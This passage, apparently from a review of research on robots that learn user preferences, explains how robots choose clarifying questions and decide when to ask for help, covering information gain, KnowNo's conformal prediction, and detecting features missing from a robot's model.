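The coffee robot's beliefs may also be wrong before it asks anything. If it learned from demonstrations that neglected the laptop, it may conclude that the laptop almost certainly doesn't matter and give it a probability of 0.05, with 0.57 for the person and 0.38 for height. Even if the user always answers correctly, the robot will then expect to gain only 0.29 bits from asking about the laptop, compared with 0.99 from asking about the person, so it will avoid the question it most needs to ask.

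Merker and colleagues address this in *Asking Smarter Questions*. They begin with the diagnosis from their earlier method, ASQ, which sorts the features into well-taught, underspecified and irrelevant ones. Then they correct the belief one group at a time before choosing any questions:

- For well-taught features, the robot keeps the weights it learned from the demonstrations, along with its degree of certainty about them.
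- For underspecified features, it discards what it learned. The weight can be anything, and only the user's answers will settle it.
- For irrelevant features, it assumes a weight close to zero. GPT-5.2 votes ten times on whether a feature is irrelevant, and the more votes in favour, the more firmly the robot holds the weight near zero.

The robot then shows pairs of routes, choosing each pair for its expected information gain. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty is about underspecified features, so the most informative pairs differ in those features. The robot therefore asks about the laptop without needing a special rule.

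Merker and colleagues tested the method in two simulated scenes, the coffee table and a kitchen where the robot carries a utensil past a stove, a person and an overhead rack. A simulated teacher gave ten demonstrations, neglecting one or two of the four features that mattered, and then answered questions. The score compares the routes the robot ranked highest with the best and worst available. Averaged over all 20 combinations of scene and neglected features, the corrected belief scored 13.0% higher than the standard method after five questions and 11.3% higher after ten. The largest gain, 30.8%, came after four questions in the kitchen scene, when the teacher had neglected both the distance to the person and whether the utensil pointed at them.

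They also tested other versions of the method. Correcting the robot's belief about only the irrelevant features helped, but less than the full correction, so much of the benefit came from discarding misleading evidence about neglected features. Asking about the neglected features without correcting the belief was also slower than the full method, because the robot still had to overcome its old belief with every answer.

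If the robot mistakes a well-taught feature for a neglected one, the correction makes it discard a good weight and start from zero. It then performs worse until the user's answers have replaced what it lost.

Merker and colleagues also tested the method on a real robot arm carrying a knife near a stove and a cat. After ten questions, the routes learned with the corrected belief kept the knife away from both and pointed it away from the cat. When the demonstrations had neglected the cat, the routes learned with the standard method still passed much closer to it. When the demonstrations had neglected the direction of the blade, all the methods produced similar routes. The simulated routes varied so much in blade direction that almost any pair gave some information about it. Routes that stayed clear of both the cat and the stove were rarer, so fewer pairs could teach the robot to balance the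 two.

### Telling the user what to attend to

Even a well-chosen pair of routes may still differ slightly in other ways, and the user may choose based on one of those differences. Merker and colleagues therefore let the robot explain which feature it is uncertain about and ask the user to focus on it. The robot then interprets the choice as if it depended only on that feature.

They tested the corrected belief and the explanation with 12 people in the coffee scene. Each person worked through all four combinations and answered ten questions for each of two tasks, one with the laptop neglected and one with the person neglected. The corrected belief and the explanation each significantly improved the score after ten questions. Alone, they helped about equally, and together they helped more than their separate effects would suggest.

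| | Workload (0–100, lower is easier) | Average rank (1 = most preferred) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard belief, no explanation | 24.7 | 2.75 |
| Corrected belief, no explanation | 25.1 | 3.00 |
| Standard belief, explanation | 17.6 | 2.17 |
| Corrected belief and explanation | 17.2 | 2.08 |

The explanation reduced workload significantly, and people found the questions easier to answer and their purpose clearer. Correcting the belief did not change workload, which is unsurprising, since the user sees similar questions either way. Preferences did not differ significantly. Some participants liked the cue, but one preferred to balance the features themselves, and another was unsure how much priority to give the named feature over the others.

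Merker and colleagues compared these workload ratings with those from the earlier ASQ study, in which a different group of 12 people guided the arm by hand. People rated choosing between routes as far less physically demanding (3.8 against 31.7). Overall workload was also lower (17.4 against 24.2), but not significantly, and the difference almost disappeared when physical demand was left out, so there is little sign that choosing takes less mental effort.

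In simulation, explanations had a drawback that didn't appear in the study with people. When the teacher had neglected one feature, the robot learned quickly from the first few explained choices and then got worse. Only the proportions of the weights affect which route is best, so the method limits their overall size. This limit caused the decline, because if the squares of the weights must add up to no more than 1, a large weight on one feature leaves less room for the rest.

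Suppose the user cares equally about the laptop and the person, so both true weights are about 0.7. The demonstrations taught the robot a weight of 0.9 for the person and nothing about the laptop. The user now chooses the route farther from the laptop time after time, because the robot has asked them to focus on it. A larger laptop weight makes such consistent choices more probable, so the weight keeps growing. When it reaches 0.95, the weight on the person can be at most 0.31, and the robot will carry hot coffee past the user's body to keep it away from the laptop. None of the user's answers could have prevented this, because none of them concerned the balance between the two. (The weights are again illustrative.)

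With the standard belief, explanations were worse than no explanations in all the simulated settings once enough questions had been asked, but real people did better with them. This is probably because the simulated users weighed every feature reliably without an explanation, so an explanation could only take information away. Real people comparing two moving arms probably can't attend to four features at once. Ten questions may also have been too few for explanations to start doing worse.

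Merker and colleagues suggest widening the explanation as the robot becomes more certain, so that later questions also cover the features it learned well. The coffee robot would first ask about the laptop alone, and then show Tuesday's pair, where the user has to weigh the laptop against their own body. Nobody has tested with people when to make the switch.

As in the earlier ASQ study, the robot received the correct diagnosis and participants were told the four goals in advance. So the results show that people can give the robot better evidence about a feature they already know matters.

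### Looking past the next question

All of these methods choose one question at a time, so they can miss questions that are useful only in combination. Suppose the robot has to pass on one side of the user, who is facing it. Asking "Left or right?" gives no information about the route if the robot doesn't know whether the user means their own left or the robot's. Asking "When you say left, do you mean yours or mine?" gives none either. Together, the two answers give a full bit. A system that always picks the question with the highest immediate gain has no basis for choosing either.

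*Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) acknowledges this weakness and trains a model to gather information without calculating the gain of each question as it goes. *CA-BED* (2026) keeps the calculation and extends it to plan over several turns. Planning ahead takes a lot of computation because the system has to consider every answer the user might give and every question it might then ask. In the coffee example, planning ahead would change nothing because starting with the laptop is already the best plan.

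A question can also reveal something about the user that doesn't affect the decision. On Monday's table, for example, the laptop question gives one bit of information about the user's weights but none about which route to take. *VISTA* (2026), which infers people's values from a few survey answers, therefore scores each question by how much it should reveal about the particular answers the system will later have to predict. It stops asking when the best remaining question scores less than a set fraction of what the best first question scored.

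## Deciding whether to ask or to act

The coffee robot should act without asking with Monday's table and ask first with Tuesday's, so it needs a rule for deciding when to ask.

A robot could ask for help whenever the language model that plans its actions is less than 70% confident. But 70% confidence doesn't necessarily mean the model is right 70% of the time, so the designer couldn't tell in advance how many mistakes this rule would allow. *Conformal prediction* is a statistical method that sets the threshold from past cases with known answers, so that the error rate stays within a limit the designer chooses. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, which applies this method to robots that plan with a language model.

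### Two bowls and a microwave

Someone tells a kitchen robot to "place the bowl in the microwave", and there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. KnowNo then works as follows:

1. The language model reads the instruction and a list of the objects in view, and writes four different next steps, such as "put the plastic bowl in the microwave".
2. A program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", shuffles the five and labels them A to E.
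3. The model has to say which option is correct in a single letter. The probability it gives each letter is that option's score.
4. The program keeps every option whose score reaches the threshold. The options it keeps form the *prediction set*.
5. If the set contains exactly one option, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks the user to choose.

The method uses letters because a language model gives long sentences lower probabilities than short ones, whatever they mean. When Ren and colleagues scored the full sentences instead, the robot asked for help much more often at the same target. For instructions that were vague about numbers, it asked every time, compared with 79% of the time with letters.

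With KnowNo, the user doesn't have to read the list of options. If the options include "put peanut butter in blue plate" and "put peanut butter in green plate", and one plate is for food the user likes and the other for food they dislike, the robot can ask "Do you like peanut butter or not?" This is an abstract question about a feature, although KnowNo has no list of features and no weights.

### Setting the threshold

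The designer needs past cases in which someone has marked the right option. For each one, the program calculates a *nonconformity score*, which is high when the model gave the right option a low score:

nonconformity score = 1 − score the model gave to the right option

Suppose there are 19 past cases and the designer accepts an error rate of 10%. The program sorts the 19 nonconformity scores from smallest to largest and picks the one at this position:

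position = (number of cases + 1) × (1 − error rate) = 20 × 0.9 = 18

(If the result isn't a whole number, it rounds up.) If the 18th smallest score is 0.72, the robot keeps every option that scores at least 1 − 0.72 = 0.28. In these illustrative scenes, the remaining options have lower scores than the ones shown:

| Highest scores | Options kept | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Plastic bowl 0.55, metal bowl 0.33 | Both | Asks which bowl |
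| Plastic bowl 0.81, metal bowl 0.11 | Plastic bowl | Puts the plastic bowl in the microwave |
| "Not listed here" 0.45, plastic bowl 0.30 | Both | Asks whether the user means the plastic bowl or something else |
| Plastic bowl 0.26, metal bowl 0.24 | None | Stops for help, with no option to suggest |

The position in the list is based on how the scores rank. If the new case comes from the same source as the 19 old ones, its nonconformity score is equally likely to fall in any of the 20 places when all 20 scores are put in order. It falls in one of the lowest 18 places with probability 18/20, or 0.9. It is then no higher than 0.72, so the right option scores at least 0.28 and the robot keeps it.

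This argument doesn't require the model's scores to be accurate. A poor model gives low scores to many right options, which lowers the threshold, so the robot keeps more options and asks more often. Ren and colleagues saw this with GPT-3.5, which tended to favour the letters D and E over A and B. It still met the target, but it asked for help in 86% of kitchen tasks, compared with 67% for Google's PaLM-2L.

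A stricter error rate has the same effect. At 5%, the position is 20 × 0.95 = 19, so the threshold depends on the worst of the past cases. If the model scored the right option at only 0.07 in that case, the robot keeps every option that scores 0.07 or more, so it asks about the bowls even when the scores are 0.81 and 0.11. With fewer than nine past cases, no threshold can achieve a 10% error rate, and the robot has to keep every option.

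Suppose that, for Tuesday's table, the model's scores for the three routes match the robot's beliefs of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A threshold of 0.28 keeps the route close by the person and the route round the far edge, and the robot asks the user to choose between them. On Monday the straight line is worse than the detour under every hypothesis, so the detour gets nearly all the probability and the robot acts without asking. Because KnowNo scores actions, it asks only when its uncertainty could change what it does next. But on Tuesday, a user who cares about height would not be offered their preferred route, and the robot would have to stop. This is one of the errors that the 10% allows for.

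### What the guarantee promises

If the robot asks whenever more than one option is left, and the user always answers correctly, it fails only when the right option is missing from the set. A 90% chance of keeping the right option therefore gives a 90% chance of completing the task.

The 90% is an average over both the past cases the designer might have collected and future cases. With only 19 past cases, there is about a 1% chance that they are so unrepresentative that the robot will keep the right option less than 70% of the time. Ren and colleagues reduce this risk by using 400 cases and calibrating to a slightly stricter error rate than the one they promise, so that they can be 99% sure of meeting the promised rate. To promise an error rate of at most 15%, they have to calibrate to about 11%.

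The guarantee is also an average over all kinds of request. One of the kitchen instructions was "Put the soda in the drawer", and the kitchen had a top and a middle drawer. KnowNo kept only the top drawer as an option and acted without asking. The user happened to mean the top drawer, but nothing in the scene favoured it, and Ren and colleagues attributed the choice to a bias of the language model. If one request in ten were like this and half of those users meant the middle drawer, guessing would cause errors in 5% of all cases. That is well within the 15% allowed, so the robot could keep guessing about drawers indefinitely and still meet the guarantee.

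The guarantee treats all errors as equally bad, so fetching the wrong soda counts the same as putting a metal bowl in the microwave. A rule that weighs the harm from each mistake against the burden of asking a question would distinguish between them.

Three assumptions support the guarantee:

- **Future cases resemble past ones.** The rank argument fails if the new case comes from a different source, such as another kitchen with other objects.
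- **The user gives truthful and correct help.** If the robot asks in two-thirds of tasks and the user picks the wrong option one time in ten, up to about seven more tasks in a hundred will fail.
- **The robot has a correct description of the scene and can carry out its plan.** In the kitchen tests, the robot chose the right plan 87% of the time but completed only 76% of the tasks, because its movements succeeded only about 86% of the time.

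### Tasks with several steps

Tidying a table takes several decisions. If the robot had a 90% chance of keeping the right option at each of three steps and the errors were independent, it would have only about a 73% chance of doing so at all three. But the errors aren't independent, because each action changes what the robot sees next.

Ren and colleagues solve this by treating a whole task as one case. Its score is the lowest score the model gave to the right action at any step. If the right actions in a three-step task scored 0.90, 0.40 and 0.75, the task scores 0.40 and its nonconformity score is 0.60. The program calculates the threshold from these task scores as before, and the robot applies it at every step. If a task's lowest score reaches the threshold, the prediction set includes the right action at every step. The robot then takes the right action each time, alone or after asking,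 so it keeps encountering the situations the designer calibrated for.

The lowest of several scores is usually lower than a single score, so longer tasks lead to lower thresholds and more questions.

Some requests have several acceptable answers, as when either a Coke or a Pepsi would satisfy "Bring me a cola." For such requests, KnowNo calibrates on whichever acceptable option the model scored highest, so the guarantee is only that the set will contain at least one acceptable option. The robot can then bring a Coke without asking, which is usually what the user would want.

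### An option that isn't on the list

The fifth option, "an option not listed here", covers any step the model did not list, and it gets a score like the others. If it is in the prediction set and none of the listed steps is right, the user says what to do instead.

Without the "not listed here" option, the model would have to spread its probability over the four steps it wrote, even if it had missed the obvious one. Someone who wanted the bowl washed and then put in the microwave would have to choose between two wrong answers. The option lets the model assign some probability to its list being incomplete. But the same model writes the list and scores the option, so if it overlooked the washing, it may well give the option a low score. Calibration helps to some extent, because past cases where "not listed here" was the right answer lower the threshold if the model tended to give that option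 a low score.

KnowNo's options are actions, not features. If a user replies "take it round the other way", the reply corrects that route, but KnowNo does not infer what the user disliked about it.

### What KnowNo achieved

Ren and colleagues compared KnowNo with simpler rules in simulation and on real robots. The main alternative, Simple Set, adds options in order of their scores until the total reaches the target. For example, with a target of 85% and scores of 0.55 and 0.33, it keeps both options. Simple Set treats the model's probabilities as accurate, so its real success rate can be far from the target.

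In simulation, a robot arm followed instructions that were vague about objects ("the receptacle"), numbers ("a few blocks") or positions ("next to the green bowl"). KnowNo came closest overall to the target success rate of 85%. Across the experiments, it asked for help 10 to 24 percentage points less often than the alternatives, with the largest reduction on the vaguest instructions. Asking the model to list the plausible options did worst, with 35% success on positions. Having the model label its choice "certain" or "uncertain" worked well at some success levels, but the designer could not choose the level.

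The real-robot experiments compared the method with Simple Set, tuned so that both chose the right plan equally often. In the sorting task, an arm put toy food on one plate if a simulated person liked it and on another if they didn't. The prompt included the person's preferences for only 10 of the 28 items. In the kitchen task, a wheeled robot fetched, stored and threw away things from a counter.

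| | Sorting: tasks completed | Sorting: steps with help | Sorting: trials with help | Kitchen: tasks completed | Kitchen: tasks with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 74% | 58% | 92% | 76% | 67% |
| Simple Set | 72% | 72% | 100% | 75% | 81% |
| Never asks | 38% | 0% | 0% | 51% | 0% |

Asking nearly doubled the success rate in the sorting task, but the robot had to interrupt the person at least once in 92% of the trials. The target success rate was only 75%, and a higher target would have required more questions.

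These 2023 results used PaLM-2L, which is now far behind current models. A current model would probably do much better without help, for instance by working out from the ten known tastes that this person likes healthy food, but it would still have to guess about drawers.

Labeling the 400 calibration cases took about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for the multi-step task. The researchers could generate these cases from templates because they had written down the possible scenes and instructions themselves, but nobody has such a list for a real kitchen.

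### Questions about things that are clear

A robot's *help rate* is the share of steps or tasks in which it asks for help. This doesn't show whether the robot asked at the right times, so *Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fernández Fisac, 2024) counts two kinds of mistake separately. A robot *over-asks* when it asks although the request is clear, and *oversteps* when it acts without asking and is wrong.

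By this measure, asking about the two bowls can be a mistake. Only the plastic bowl is safe in a microwave, so Liang and colleagues class a choice between plastic and metal as clear once the robot considers safety. A robot that asks also offers the user a dangerous option. In a test of only hazardous scenes, 64% of KnowNo's prediction sets included an unsafe option, even with GPT-4.

Their remedy is to have the model explain the situation before it scores the options. They first collect 400 example tasks with the valid options marked, and the model explains why those options are valid. For a new request, the program adds the three most similar examples to the prompt. The model then reasons about the request in the same way, and can either name the valid options directly or score the options for conformal prediction.

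These are the results for 200 household tasks with GPT-4 Turbo and a target of 85%:

| | Right option kept | Asked for help | Over-asked (share of clear requests) | Overstepped (share of times it acted alone) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 84.5% | 77.5% | 51.3% | 35.3% |
| Model lists the options, no explanation | 82.5% | 63.0% | 3.8% | 36.2% |
| Explanation, then conformal prediction | 87.5% | 63.0% | 6.4% | 21.6% |
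| Explanation, then model lists the options | 96.5% | 67.5% | 0.0% | 3.8% |

KnowNo roughly met its target, but asked for clarification on about half of the clear requests. Adding the explanations almost eliminated these unnecessary questions while still meeting the target. The best results by far came from explaining and then naming the valid options, without any threshold. This method has no guarantee because its error rate can't be set in advance, but in this test it made far fewer errors than the methods with a guarantee. The comparison slightly favours the methods with explanations, because they had 400 labelled examples to learn from on top of the 400 for calibration. On an easier set of tasks, about 100 examples were enough.

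In Ren and colleagues' own experiments with the weaker PaLM-2L, asking the model to list the options did worst. The results with GPT-4 suggest that as models improve, what they write about their uncertainty becomes more useful relative to the probabilities they assign to single letters.

*AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of trigger on a harder set of kitchen tasks. Each task has a clear version and a vague version that differ as little as possible. For example, in a kitchen with a glass mug and a ceramic mug, the robot is told to make coffee and pour it into a ceramic mug in one version and into "a mug" in the other. A good trigger should produce a larger prediction set for the vague version. The 1,000 pairs also include vague requests that common sense or safety can settle, and the robot should mostly not ask about those.

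They first repeated KnowNo's test on its kitchen data with GPT-3.5 and got results similar to the original, with a 79% success rate and an 80% help rate. On the new tasks, KnowNo's set was larger for the vague version in only 27% of pairs with GPT-3.5 and 16% with GPT-4. The paper's text gives these figures as below 10%, which doesn't match its table. The methods mostly either always asked or never asked. In most comparisons, a model that labelled its own choice "certain" or "uncertain" predicted what the user wanted better than KnowNo, but it was no better at telling the two versions apart.

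Overconfidence probably explains the all-or-nothing behaviour. Suppose a model gives its top option a score of 0.98 every time. If that option is right often enough to meet the target, the threshold stays high and the robot never asks. If it isn't, the threshold has to drop almost to zero to include the right option, which also includes nearly every other option, so the robot almost always asks. The guarantee can hold in both situations even though the robot's questions don't depend on how vague the request is.

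AmbiK tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two small Llama models, the newest from 2024. The results therefore show a weakness of letter probabilities in older models, and current models might produce more useful probabilities.

### Not knowing what the user wants and not knowing how to do it

The right option may score low because the request is vague or because the model is bad at the task. Asking "Which bowl?" helps with a vague request. But if the model can't find its way to the microwave, the user has to take over the planning.

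*CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) deals mostly with the second cause. It uses Gemma3-1B, a very small model, to move a simulated agent around a grid. The missions are clear, such as "put the yellow ball next to the red key", and at each step the model picks one of six actions, such as "turn left". Without training, the model gave high scores to wrong actions so often that conformal prediction had to keep all six at every step, so the agent always asked for help.

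They train the model on 4,000 missions with a penalty for prediction sets that are larger than necessary:

training loss = usual loss + 0.1 × (score of the strongest wrong action − threshold)

The penalty applies only if the set contains both the right action and the strongest wrong one. With a threshold of 0.28, a right action at 0.55 and a wrong one at 0.33, the penalty term is 0.05, and training pushes the wrong action's score down. If the right action scores only 0.20, it isn't in the set, and the model learns from the usual loss alone. This matters because an earlier method that penalised large sets from the start never learned anything from such an overconfident model. The program keeps recalculating the threshold as the model changes during training.

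| Target | Help rate, ordinary training | Help rate, CoFineLLM | Missions without any help, ordinary training | Missions without any help, CoFineLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 3.7% | 1.0% | 76.3% | 92.2% |
| 90% | 7.2% | 4.4% | 60.0% | 70.3% |
| 95% | 12.7% | 9.7% | 41.2% | 49.8% |
| 96% | 14.4% | 13.3% | 37.8% | 38.3% |

Ordinary training produced most of the improvement, cutting the help rate at the 95% target from 100% to 12.7%. The extra penalty cut it by another three points and made hardly any difference at the strictest target. CoFineLLM trains the model to need less help, not to ask better questions. When the uncertainty is about the user's wishes, a smaller prediction set is worthwhile only if the model has learned something about those wishes. Otherwise, a model trained to be confident about drawers would only guess more often.

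Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, have the robot tell the two causes apart. The robot's control program proposes several ways of moving, a second program predicts how each would turn out, and a Gemini model describes the results in words, for example that the block ends up in the back right hole. The model then scores the descriptions against the instruction, together with the option "none of the above". There are three possible outcomes:

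- If the prediction set contains one movement, the robot carries it out.
- If it contains several options, the robot asks a question such as "Did you want it on the left or right?"
- If it contains only "none of the above", the robot can't do the task yet, and it asks a person to guide it so that it can learn from the correction.

In KnowNo, "an option not listed here" means that the model's list of plans is incomplete, and the user supplies a better plan, which the robot is assumed to be able to carry out. For Yuan and colleagues, "none of the above" means that the robot can't produce any movement that would do what the user asked, so a better instruction wouldn't help. Telling these cases apart saves the user effort, because answering a question takes a sentence and guiding the arm takes much longer.

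Yuan and colleagues also change the calibration to discourage guessing. When several results fit the instruction, KnowNo calibrates on the one the model scored highest, while they use the one it scored lowest. If the model scores the top drawer at 0.70 and the middle one at 0.20, and both fit the instruction, KnowNo's nonconformity score is 0.30 and theirs is 0.80. Many such cases lower the threshold enough to keep both drawers, so the robot asks. Yuan and colleagues report a 30% improvement in ambiguous situations over earlier methods that did not calibrate the model. The drawback is that the robot will also ask about choices that don't matter to the user, such as Coke or Pepsi for someone who just wants a cola.

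A language model can also rate the two kinds of uncertainty itself. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), an agent rates how unclear the request is from 0 to 1 before each action and separately rates its confidence in the action. The prompt defines 0 as a goal with exactly one correct solution and tells the agent to consider whether a real user would be happy with any valid option or probably has a particular one in mind. This question separates the cola case from the drawer case, which KnowNo's scores can't do. A self-rating has no guaranteed error rate, but the rank argument works for any kind of score, so a designer could calibrate these ratings on past cases too.

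### When new cases differ from the old ones

The guarantee does not cover a robot that moves to a different kitchen. Two of the studies examined this kind of change by calibrating on one kind of task and testing on another.

| What changed after calibration | Method and model | Target | Right option kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only clear instructions | KnowNo, GPT-3.5 | 85% | 90.5% |
| Only clear instructions | KnowNo, GPT-4 | 85% | 95.0% |
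| Only ambiguous instructions | KnowNo, GPT-3.5 | 85% | 84.5% |
| Only ambiguous instructions | KnowNo, GPT-4 | 85% | 93.5% |
| New objects and instructions | KnowNo, GPT-3.5 | 85% | 80.0% |
| New objects and instructions | KnowNo, GPT-4 | 85% | 85.0% |
| New grid, with cones, hydrants and cars | Ordinary training, Gemma3-1B | 95% | 95.1% |
| New grid, with cones, hydrants and cars | CoFineLLM, Gemma3-1B | 95% | 98.1% |

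The first six rows come from Liang and colleagues, and the last two from Wang and colleagues. The only clear shortfall is GPT-3.5's 80% on new objects and instructions. That test had 100 cases, and a method with a true rate of 85% would score 80% or less about one time in ten, so the shortfall could be due to chance. GPT-4 was on target in the same test.

This is encouraging, but the changes were mild. The new kitchen scenes still involved a robot at a counter with a few objects. The new grid was smaller, 3 by 5 squares instead of a working area of 6 by 6, and seems to have been easier. The model with ordinary training completed 58.9% of missions there without help, compared with 41.2% on the original grid. Easier cases raise the share of right options that clear an old threshold, so they can't show whether the guarantee holds for harder ones.

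In the example with 19 past cases, the robot keeps options that score 0.28 or more. If the model scored right options 0.10 lower in a new kitchen, the robot would drop every one that used to score between 0.28 and 0.38. It would then often be left with a single wrong option and act on it without asking. The robot would have no sign of the change, because the 0.28 threshold depends only on the old cases.

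The designer can restore the guarantee by labelling new cases from the new kitchen. Ren and colleagues imagine a robot that collects these cases at home by having the user say what they meant each time. In their kitchen test, KnowNo asked 14 fewer questions per 100 tasks than Simple Set. At that rate, if labelling a case takes the user as much effort as answering a question, labelling 400 cases would save effort overall only after nearly 2,900 tasks. A manufacturer could reduce the work for each user by collecting cases from many households, but the cases would then represent the average household, and the promised error rate might not hold in any particular one.

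## When the feature that matters is not on the list

KnowNo includes the option "not listed here" in case the robot has overlooked an action. The coffee robot's list of features has no such option, so the robot can become certain of something false even when the user answers every question truthfully.

Suppose a white carpet lies beside the table, and some of the robot's routes pass over the carpet. This user doesn't care about the laptop, their own body or the height of the cup. They only mind coffee passing over the carpet, which is not one of the robot's three features. Assume again that exactly one thing matters to the user and that they always answer correctly.

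The robot starts with its usual probabilities. After it hears "no" about the laptop and "no" about the person, the probability of the height hypothesis rises to 1. The entropy is now zero, so no further question has any value. The robot stops asking and takes the lowest route, which crosses the carpet.

### Why no answer can reveal the carpet

With the printed papers, unreliable answers left the robot's beliefs where they started. Reliable answers make the mistake worse, because each "no" permanently rules out a hypothesis, until the robot accepts the last one left without any evidence in its favour.

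The probabilities of the three hypotheses add up to one, so the carpet has a probability of zero, and multiplying can't raise it.

The robot won't ask about the carpet either. It builds its questions from its list, so it never considers one about the carpet. Even if a designer added that question by hand, its expected information gain would be 0 bits, because under all three hypotheses the user doesn't care about the carpet and would answer "no".

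The same goes for a pair of routes that differ only in whether they cross the carpet, because every hypothesis scores both routes the same. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues assume that the robot already has a list of candidate features. When their robot asks the user to focus on certain features, it treats a pair that matches on those features as uninformative. The request could even hide a gap in the list, since a user who follows it will ignore the carpet when choosing.

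### Leaving room for something else

The designer can add a fourth hypothesis, "something else", with a starting probability of 0.1, and reduce the other three probabilities in proportion so that the total is still 1.

| | Laptop | Person | Height | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any question | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| After "no" to the laptop | 0 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| After "no" to the person | 0 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
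| After "no" to height | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

After the same two answers that made it certain before, the robot now gives "something else" a probability of 0.36. Asking about height should give it 0.94 bits of information, so it asks, and the third "no" shows that the feature that matters is not on its list. Even if one answer in ten is wrong, three "no"s raise the probability of "something else" from 0.1 to 0.5.

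The result depends on the starting probability of "something else". If it started at 0.01, it would reach only 0.05 after two "no"s, and a robot that acts once it is 95% sure would go ahead with the lowest route. A designer could set the starting probability by counting how often the feature that mattered to past users was missing from the list.

Assuming that only one thing matters does more harm here than before. If the user cares about both the laptop and the carpet, they will say "yes" to the first question, and the probability of "something else" will drop to zero along with those of the person and height. A better model would give "something else" its own probability, which a "yes" to the laptop wouldn't reduce.

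Even then, "something else" can't rank two routes, because it has no feature to measure. It only shows that the robot's prepared questions are no longer enough. The obvious next step is to ask an open question, such as "Is there anything else about the route that matters to you?" The robot can't calculate the information gain of this question, because that requires a list of possible answers and their probabilities. The designer has to add a rule instead, such as asking the open question whenever the probability of "something else" passes 0.3.

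### Preferences between routes that should tie

A robot can also look for a gap in its list by asking the user to choose between routes that are equal on all three listed features. Suppose it shows the user eight such pairs, and in each pair one route passes to the left of the table and the other to the right, where the carpet is. If the list is complete, the user has no reason to prefer either side and should choose at random, so the chance of picking the same side all eight times is 1 in 128. If the user does pick the same side every time, the robot has good reason to think that its list lacks something to do with the side of the table.

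Eight questions is a lot for someone who wants coffee, and a system that ranks questions by expected information gain would never choose these. The test is shorter if the user can answer "either is fine." With the error rates assumed earlier, an indifferent user would pick a route only one time in ten, and any particular route one time in twenty. The chance of that user picking the same route twice in a row is then 1 in 200.

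The robot also needs to decide beforehand which difference it is testing. If it searches the same eight answers for a pattern in twenty unrelated properties of the routes, such as speed or the direction of the handle, the chance that at least one property matches the answers by accident is about one in seven.

### Measuring how well the list explains a person

The way people guide or push a robot's arm can also reveal that the list is incomplete. Bobu and colleagues presented a way to measure this for pushes in 2018 and extended it to full demonstrations in 2020. Most methods fix β, the reliability of people's choices, in advance, but theirs infers it together with the weights.

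For demonstrations, their robot considers 19 sets of weights, each with nine values of β from 0.01 to 100. If a demonstration scores well under one set of weights, the robot assigns most of the probability to that set at a high β. If the demonstration looks arbitrary under every set, the robot spreads the probability over all the sets at the lowest β, which describes a person acting almost at random. A low β for every set suggests that the person wants something the robot cannot represent.

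Twelve people guided a real robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee across a laptop, from a cupboard shelf to a table. The robot's list of features contained the efficiency of the movement, the distance from the table and the distance from the laptop. When the researchers asked people to keep the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the right weights. When they asked people to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which was not on the list, the robot had low confidence in every set of weights.

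The measure failed after the researchers changed the starting position. Some of the routes that avoided the person's body now also stayed well away from the laptop, and the robot became confident that these people cared about the laptop. The same would happen on the coffee table if the carpet lay on the laptop's side. A user steering around the carpet would seem to be protecting the laptop, and the robot would have no sign that a feature was missing from its list until somebody moved the laptop.

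The robot also raised a false alarm when the relevant feature, distance from the table, was on its list. It added up this distance along the whole route, so the best route dropped to the table at once and stayed there. Most people lowered the cup gradually, which felt more natural. The listed features therefore seemed to explain a single demonstration poorly, and the robot needed all 12 demonstrations to identify the right feature with reasonable confidence.

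For pushes, the robot compares the effort the person used with the least effort that would have had the same effect on the listed features:

β = k ÷ (2λ × (effort of the actual push − effort of the gentlest equivalent push))

Here effort is the squared size of the push, k is the number of independent directions in which the push can act, and λ is how much people dislike effort. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose the robot's only feature is height. Someone who wants the cup lower pushes down with an effort of 4 when 3 would have been enough, so the difference is 1. Someone else pushes the cup sideways off the carpet with an effort of 25, and the arm happens to sink a little. A downward push with an effort of 1 would have lowered the arm just as much, so the difference is 24 and β is 24 times lower than for the first push. The robot uses β to estimate the probability that the push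 was about a listed feature, and the lower that probability is, the less the robot changes its weights.

Twelve other people tested this by correcting a robot that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. When the feature they were correcting was missing from the list, the robot that estimated β had significantly better feature values than one with a fixed β, and participants noticed fewer unwanted changes to the rest of the task. When the feature was on the list, the two did about equally well. Estimating β only kept the robot from learning something false, and the robot still had no way to learn that the cup should be upright.

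Bobu and colleagues also note that the method can't tell whether a low β means that a feature is missing or that the model of how people choose is wrong. A longer list makes missing features harder to detect, because a few demonstrations will nearly always fit some combination of many features. They conclude that a robot with a rich set of hypotheses needs more, and more varied, input before it can notice that none of them is right.

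### Teaching the robot a new feature

Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, use the same measure to decide when the robot should ask for help. When β falls below a threshold after a push, the robot asks the person to teach it the missing feature through *feature traces*. The person places the arm where the feature is strongest, for example directly above the laptop, and moves it away until the distance feels comfortable.

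A trace contains much more information than one label, because the feature should be weaker at every point than at all the points before it. A trace with 31 positions, which was about the average, gives 31 × 30 ÷ 2 = 465 comparisons. A small neural network φ learns to reproduce them:

probability that position a has more of the feature than position b = e^φ(a) ÷ (e^φ(a) + e^φ(b))

Training also moves all the starting points towards one value and all the end points towards another. The robot adds the finished feature to its list with a weight of zero, then updates the weight using the push it could not explain, which had revealed the gap.

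When an expert taught a real arm, four traces were enough for simple features such as distance from the laptop, but a feature that penalised passing over or between two objects needed more. In a second study, 12 people with technical backgrounds each taught three features, using ten traces for each. Because of the pandemic, they dragged a simulated arm with a mouse, which several complained about. The errors in their features were much closer to the expert's than to those of an untrained network.

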